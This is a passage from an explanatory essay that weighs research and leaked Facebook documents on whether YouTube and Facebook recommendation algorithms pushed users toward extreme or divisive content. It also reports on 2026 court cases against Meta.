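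They ran the experiment two or three times for most users, which produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos. On average, all three ways of following recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the real users' choices. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right news. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to videos a centrist user had watched. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the up next list within about 30 videos, although a few were still on the homepage after 90.

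This is strong evidence that YouTube was not pushing its typical viewer toward the extremes in early 2023, when the bots ran. But the study does not test the system Chaslot described, which YouTube changed substantially in 2019, before any of these viewing histories began. Hosseinmardi and colleagues say that testing the earlier system would mean recreating it, which is impossible as far as they know.

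The study also measured partisanship, which does not clearly apply to a film about a flat earth. But the researchers got similar results when they scored channels by how anti-establishment they were, which is closer to Chaslot's concern.

A harder problem is that recommendations had already helped shape what the real users watched. If someone picked the most extreme of twenty suggestions, that choice would count as the person's own preference, although YouTube had suggested the video. So would a taste acquired from recommendations years earlier. The experiment compares following recommendations blindly with normal use of YouTube, and nobody in it uses YouTube without recommendations.

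### Experiments on people

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total. In three of these, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four suggestions, up to four times. Three of the four suggestions had the same political slant as the video they had just watched for some participants, and two did for the others.

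The mix of suggestions changed what people watched. Liberals who got the slanted lists chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives who got them chose conservative videos 12 points more often. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points. But people's opinions hardly changed. Most effects on policy views were indistinguishable from zero, and the largest clear effect was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, people who watched a series of increasingly extreme videos changed their minds no more than people whose videos stayed at the same level.

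These results fit those of the bot study. People tend to watch more of a kind of video when a list contains more of it, and by 2023 YouTube's lists offered strong partisans milder videos than those viewers chose for themselves. Chaslot was therefore right that recommendations can change what people watch. Whether they lead to more extreme viewing depends on what YouTube has set its software to favor.

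The experiments can't show whether years of such viewing would change someone's beliefs. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average, and the researchers avoided topics such as vaccine skepticism and white nationalism for ethical reasons. Liu and colleagues also say they cannot rule out effects on small, vulnerable groups.

*Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (Chandio and Nithyanand, 2026) followed people for longer, combining a year of viewing records with surveys from before and after. Fifty-two people had become markedly more willing to support illegal or violent action in favor of their views. The videos they watched contained 13 percent more language of grievance and 7 percent more anger than those watched by 286 people whose attitudes had stayed about the same. However, both measures fell in the first group's viewing over the year, the opposite of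 what we would expect if they had been moving toward ever more extreme material. The researchers also didn't separate videos that YouTube had recommended from those people had looked for, so the study can't show what caused the difference.

Former conspiracy theorists interviewed for *'I think youtube's turning me into a flat earther'* described finding conspiracy videos when they were lonely or after events like a breakup or the death of a parent. They can't know what they would have watched otherwise. But few people are in that position, so a 23-minute experiment or an average over 125 users could easily miss an effect on them.

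*The cultural ecology of social media*, a 2026 review, takes the bot studies to mean that radicalization on YouTube comes mainly from preferences people already had. That is a reasonable reading for recent years. There is less evidence on the older system, and some of the most useful comes from YouTube itself. In 2017 the company limited features such as recommendations, comments and sharing for white supremacist and similar videos, and it later reported that views of them fell by 80 percent on average. Unlike YouTube's figures for borderline content, this one seems to include views that didn't come from recommendations, so it suggests that much of the audience did not look for the videos once YouTube stopped promoting them. Because YouTube limited several features at once, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from the change to recommendations.

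## What the leaked documents show Facebook knew

Facebook's researchers had warned senior executives about divisive content well before Frances Haugen leaked internal documents. In May 2020, Jeff Horwitz and Deepa Seetharaman of The Wall Street Journal reported on the 2018 presentation that Fisher learned of only after his visit to the company. One slide read, "Our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." The researchers warned that if nothing changed, Facebook would show people more and more divisive material to hold their attention.

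The reporters also described a 2016 presentation in which a company researcher attributed 64 percent of all extremist group joins to Facebook's own recommendation tools. DiResta had lacked this kind of figure for anti-vaccine groups. Some of the people who joined extremist groups through the tools might have found them anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many joined because of the tools.

According to the newspaper, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives largely shelved the research and weakened or blocked proposals based on it. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, replied that the article left out what the company had done to reduce polarization. The dispute was mostly about how executives had responded to the warning, and less about whether they knew about it.

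### Haugen and her files

Haugen worked at Facebook from June 2019 to May 2021. As a product manager, she helped decide what her team would build. She worked on political misinformation in one of the integrity teams, which studied harms on the platform and tried to reduce them, and later on counterespionage. Some summaries of Fisher's book get her job or her dates wrong.

After Frances Haugen testified to the Senate in October 2021, Facebook described her as a former product manager who had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision meeting with top executives. This is a fair objection to her testimony about what those executives thought, but it matters less for the documents, which other people wrote.

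She took more than 1,300 documents, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. She gave them to The Wall Street Journal and to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what American companies tell investors. Congress received redacted copies, which a larger group of news organizations then obtained. Michigan Public's *The Facebook Papers* summarizes her accusation that Facebook's leaders repeatedly and knowingly put the company's image and profits ahead of the public good, even at the risk of violence.

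Jacob's files were rules for removing posts. Haugen's included research, experiments and staff arguments about ranking, so they are much more relevant to Fisher's thesis. But she chose what to copy, and Zuckerberg told investors that the coverage was a coordinated effort to use the documents selectively and "paint a false picture of our company."

### How the points system worked

In January 2018 Facebook introduced a measure called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Zuckerberg presented it as a way to put personal connections ahead of viral news and videos. The company also worried that people were talking to each other less on the site.

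Under MSI, Facebook gave a post points for how people responded to it. The Wall Street Journal reported that a like counted 1 point, while an emoji reaction or a reshare without text counted 5. A substantial comment or a reshare with text could count 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the poster and the person responding were, so a friend's comment was worth more than a stranger's.

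Under these rules, 20 angry reactions were worth 100 points, as much as 100 likes.

To rank a feed, however, the software has to score a post before the user reacts to it. It estimates how likely the user is to do each thing, multiplies each probability by its points, and adds up the results. Suppose that someone has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and no chance of reacting angrily to it. The same person has a 3 percent chance of liking a political post and a 3 percent chance of giving it an angry reaction. Leaving out comments and reshares, the scores are:

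| Points for an angry reaction | Holiday photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The political post ranks first if an anger reaction is worth 5 or 4 points, even though the user is more likely to react to the photo. The photo ranks first if anger is worth 1.5 points or nothing.

The formula also affected the people who write posts. In a 2019 internal report, Facebook staff passed on complaints from European political parties about the 2018 change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of it. This is the parties' own explanation, and they have reasons to blame Facebook for their tone. Still, their account describes a change in what there was to read, which a study of individual users would miss.

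### The angry reaction from 5 points to zero

Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, published in The Washington Post, that Facebook began weighting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, before MSI. Choosing an emoji took an extra step, so Facebook reasoned that it indicated a stronger response than a like (Nieman Lab, 2021). An employee asked at the time whether the weighting would fill the feed with more controversial than agreeable posts. Another warned that it could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait.

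In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of all the emoji reactions to 4 points. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic material and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving anger a lower weight than other emotions, but managers turned this down. In 2020 the company cut all the reactions to 1.5 points, and that September it set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2.

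After Facebook changed one number, its data scientists found that people saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook did not change. This is some of the best evidence in the papers because the company measured the effect of a single change. It also weakens the argument that Facebook had to choose between safety and engagement, at least for this change.

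The angry reaction was only a small part of the formula, though. According to a 2020 document that Merrill and Oremus cite, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. At 5 points each, the angry reactions would have been worth about 2 billion points, compared with 63 billion for the likes. They could matter a lot for political posts, where they were concentrated, but they can't explain how the whole feed was ranked. Comments, at up to 30 points each, may have done more to lift posts that started arguments.

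The scores also made it harder for Facebook to demote harmful posts. When its software classified a post as harmful, it could cut the post's score in half. Nieman Lab reports that a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

### What Zuckerberg decided about reshares

Fisher also describes a test of limits on repeated reshares, where a post passes from one person to a friend, then to that friend's friend, and so on. He writes that the limits reduced misinformation by up to 38 percent. Each reshare takes a post further from people who know its author, and Facebook's researchers had found that posts at the end of long chains were more often false.

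The documents on Zuckerberg's decision concern a related part of the formula. Facebook's software gave a post extra points if it predicted that people further down the chain would interact with it. Staff had tested removing this bonus for political and health posts, and Facebook removed it for those posts in spring 2020. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a published file about this change among the company's 2020 announcements.

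In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led work on these problems, brought Zuckerberg a proposal to go further. She wrote to colleagues afterward that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad." He was open to testing the idea, she wrote, but Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." So Zuckerberg did not reject every limit on resharing, but he had heard that the bonus helped false posts spread and still would not accept the wider fix if it reduced engagement much. This is Stepanov's secondhand account of his position, though she wrote it right away, to people who had to act on it.

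This document is the strongest evidence in the collection of what Zuckerberg himself knew. It is about the spread of misinformation and does not show that he believed the bonus caused violence.

### How far up the knowledge went

Much of the other leaked material is weaker evidence of what Facebook's leaders knew. On January 6, 2021, after Donald Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol, an employee wrote on an internal message board that "we've been fueling this fire for a long time." Newspapers quoted the line widely, but it shows only that one employee blamed the company. According to Michigan Public, Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the attackers and those who had encouraged them were responsible.

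A former integrity worker told Casey Newton, in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, that many of the papers are posts and comment threads from Workplace, an internal version of Facebook where any employee could write about anything. Some writers knew the subject well, while others were putting off their real work. Because the published copies leave out names and job titles, readers often can't tell which is which. The former employee thought that the papers were newsworthy but that reporters had given many of them too much weight.

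"Is Ranking Good?", a slideshow from May 2018, answered "Probably," and noted that asking felt "slightly blasphemous at Facebook." It argued that ranking removes the drawback of collecting friends one barely knows, because the software hides their dull posts, and that this lets bad content spread further. Colleagues disagreed in the comments, and the slideshow does not establish what the company believed. The data scientists' result on angry reactions deserves more confidence because it was based on measurements.

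The 2020 civil rights audit complicates the charge that Facebook's leaders knew how the platform affected users. Facebook commissioned the audit under pressure from civil rights groups, and Laura Murphy and a team of lawyers spent two years on it. Fisher says it found that Facebook did not understand its own effects on users. The auditors put it a little differently, writing that they did not believe the company was "sufficiently attuned" to concern about polarization and to the way its algorithms inadvertently fueled extreme content. They reviewed policies and interviewed people but ran no experiments on ranking, so their report is better evidence about management than about the algorithm.

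An audit that finds executives inattentive and a whistleblower who says they knew can both be right about a company of Facebook's size. Researchers had found specific problems and executives had heard about several of them, but nobody had a good estimate of the total effect on society. It is fair to say that managers "knew" about the angry reaction and the reshare bonus if that means they had evidence of more misinformation and were slow to act. The papers contain much less evidence that they knew the platform was causing violence.

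Zuckerberg wrote in October 2021 that it was "deeply illogical" to think Facebook pushed angry content for profit, because advertisers don't want their ads beside it. But a company can accidentally set a goal that rewards such content, as Chaslot argued about watch time, and it can then hesitate to change that goal. A spokesperson told The Washington Post, about the angry reaction, that the company was still working to understand which content created negative experiences and to reduce its distribution.

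### Would turning off the ranking help?

In his epilogue, Fisher compares the platforms with HAL 9000, the spaceship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which takes its instructions to complete the mission so far that it tries to kill the crew. A surviving astronaut shuts it down. The comparison suits a system that optimizes for MSI with results its designers did not intend. It suits the history of the angry reaction less well, since people repeatedly reviewed the reaction's weight and left it in place. A feed also can't simply be shut off as HAL was, because if software stops ranking posts by engagement, something else must determine their order.

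Haugen proposed to the Senate that Facebook order posts by time. But "Is Ranking Good?", one of the documents she leaked, warned that "usage and engagement immediately drops" wherever Facebook disabled ranking, and that people liked ranked feeds better.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the remedy with Meta (Facebook's parent company, renamed in 2021). For three months around the 2020 election, they gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the usual one. The experiment included more than 20,000 people on each platform.

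People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, which supports Haugen. They also saw more political content, and the share from untrustworthy sources rose by about two-thirds, which does not support her. Their political attitudes, including hostility to the other party, did not change measurably.

In a companion experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Those people saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news. Again, polarization did not change. These results support the internal finding that reshares carry misinformation, but provide no evidence that removing them for three months makes people less hostile.

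Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, criticized the comparison because Facebook introduced emergency measures around the election, while the experiment was running. They estimated that these measures cut the share of misinformation in people's news feeds by at least 24 percent. The usual feed therefore contained less misinformation than it normally did, which would make the chronological feed look worse by comparison. The objection affects the result on untrustworthy sources more than the result on attitudes.

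The researchers also changed the feeds of individual users while everyone else's stayed the same. If Facebook switched off engagement ranking for all users, the Polish party would lose its reason to post attacks, but an experiment of this design cannot measure that effect. Three months in late 2020 also cannot undo any effects of years of earlier use.

Later research on X, formerly Twitter, also supports the idea that ranking matters. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement algorithm picked for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm picked more posts that expressed anger and hostility toward the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it picked, so engagement was a poor guide to what they wanted.

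In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days. On a 0-to-100 scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer toward the other party, and those who saw more felt about 2 points colder. The effect is small, but it appeared quickly.

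*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) may explain why switching off a feed algorithm has disappointing results. When people moved from a chronological feed to X's algorithm, their political opinions became somewhat more conservative over seven weeks. Moving people from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not have the opposite effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the switch, so the activists' posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

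X is a different platform with different owners, so this evidence doesn't measure what Facebook did in 2018. Together with the 2020 experiments, though, it suggests that Haugen was right about the problem but too hopeful about the remedy. There is better evidence for ranking particular kinds of posts lower, as Facebook did when it gave the angry reaction zero weight, than for showing all posts in chronological order.

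### The 2026 trials

American courts have since heard evidence about what Meta knew, mostly in cases about harm to young users. These cases relate to a different part of Haugen's leak and do not test Fisher's claims about political extremism. That part of the leak included a survey in which 13.5 percent of British teenage girls said their suicidal thoughts became more frequent after they joined Instagram. These self-reports alone can't show that Instagram was the cause.

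A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and awarded $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Jamaica Gleaner's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and KTSM's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube is appealing too. The verdict against YouTube concerns features that kept one user hooked and does not address whether its recommendations favored conspiracy theories.

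In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had exposed children to predators and misled consumers about the risks, and set penalties of $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund for the state's young people.

The federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on August 18. The first witness was Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had worked on safety and returned as a contractor from 2019 to 2021 to help survey teenagers on Instagram. According to Gulf Times' *Former Meta engineer resumes testimony in landmark trial over social media's harm* (2026), he told the jury that Meta tracked how much content broke its rules, but not how much harm users experienced. He read out an email in which he had told Chris Cox, the chief product officer, about the gap. An email to a named executive is much better evidence of awareness than an anonymous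 comment on Workplace, though it does not prove how much harm Instagram caused. Meta argued that Béjar's opinions went beyond his work at the company.

The jury never reached a verdict. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on August 26 for up to $17.1 billion and agreed to limits on teenagers' use of its platforms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal.

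A second New Mexico case is closer to Fisher's subject because it was about what Facebook had told the public. In September a jury found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its executives willfully deceptive. *Potential $219 billion penalty* (Hendricks, 2026) lists their subjects, which included misinformation, hate speech and the promise to enforce the rules equally. The state's lawyer had questioned Zuckerberg about "cross-check," a program exposed by Haugen's documents that gave prominent users special treatment. *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) adds that nine of the statements concerned Facebook's response to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had harvested users' data.

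In October Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that he found Facebook had kept making promises after its employees warned that it could not keep them. Of all the rulings, this one comes closest to a finding about what Facebook knew, which was that its public statements were unreliable. The state did not have to prove that Facebook's ranking made anyone more extreme.

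Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal. The jury counted almost 44 million violations by multiplying the number of statements by the number of New Mexicans who might have seen them. *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026) reports that legal experts consider this calculation the weakest part of the judgment. Meta also argues that the state never showed that any New Mexican saw the statements, relied on them or was harmed by them.
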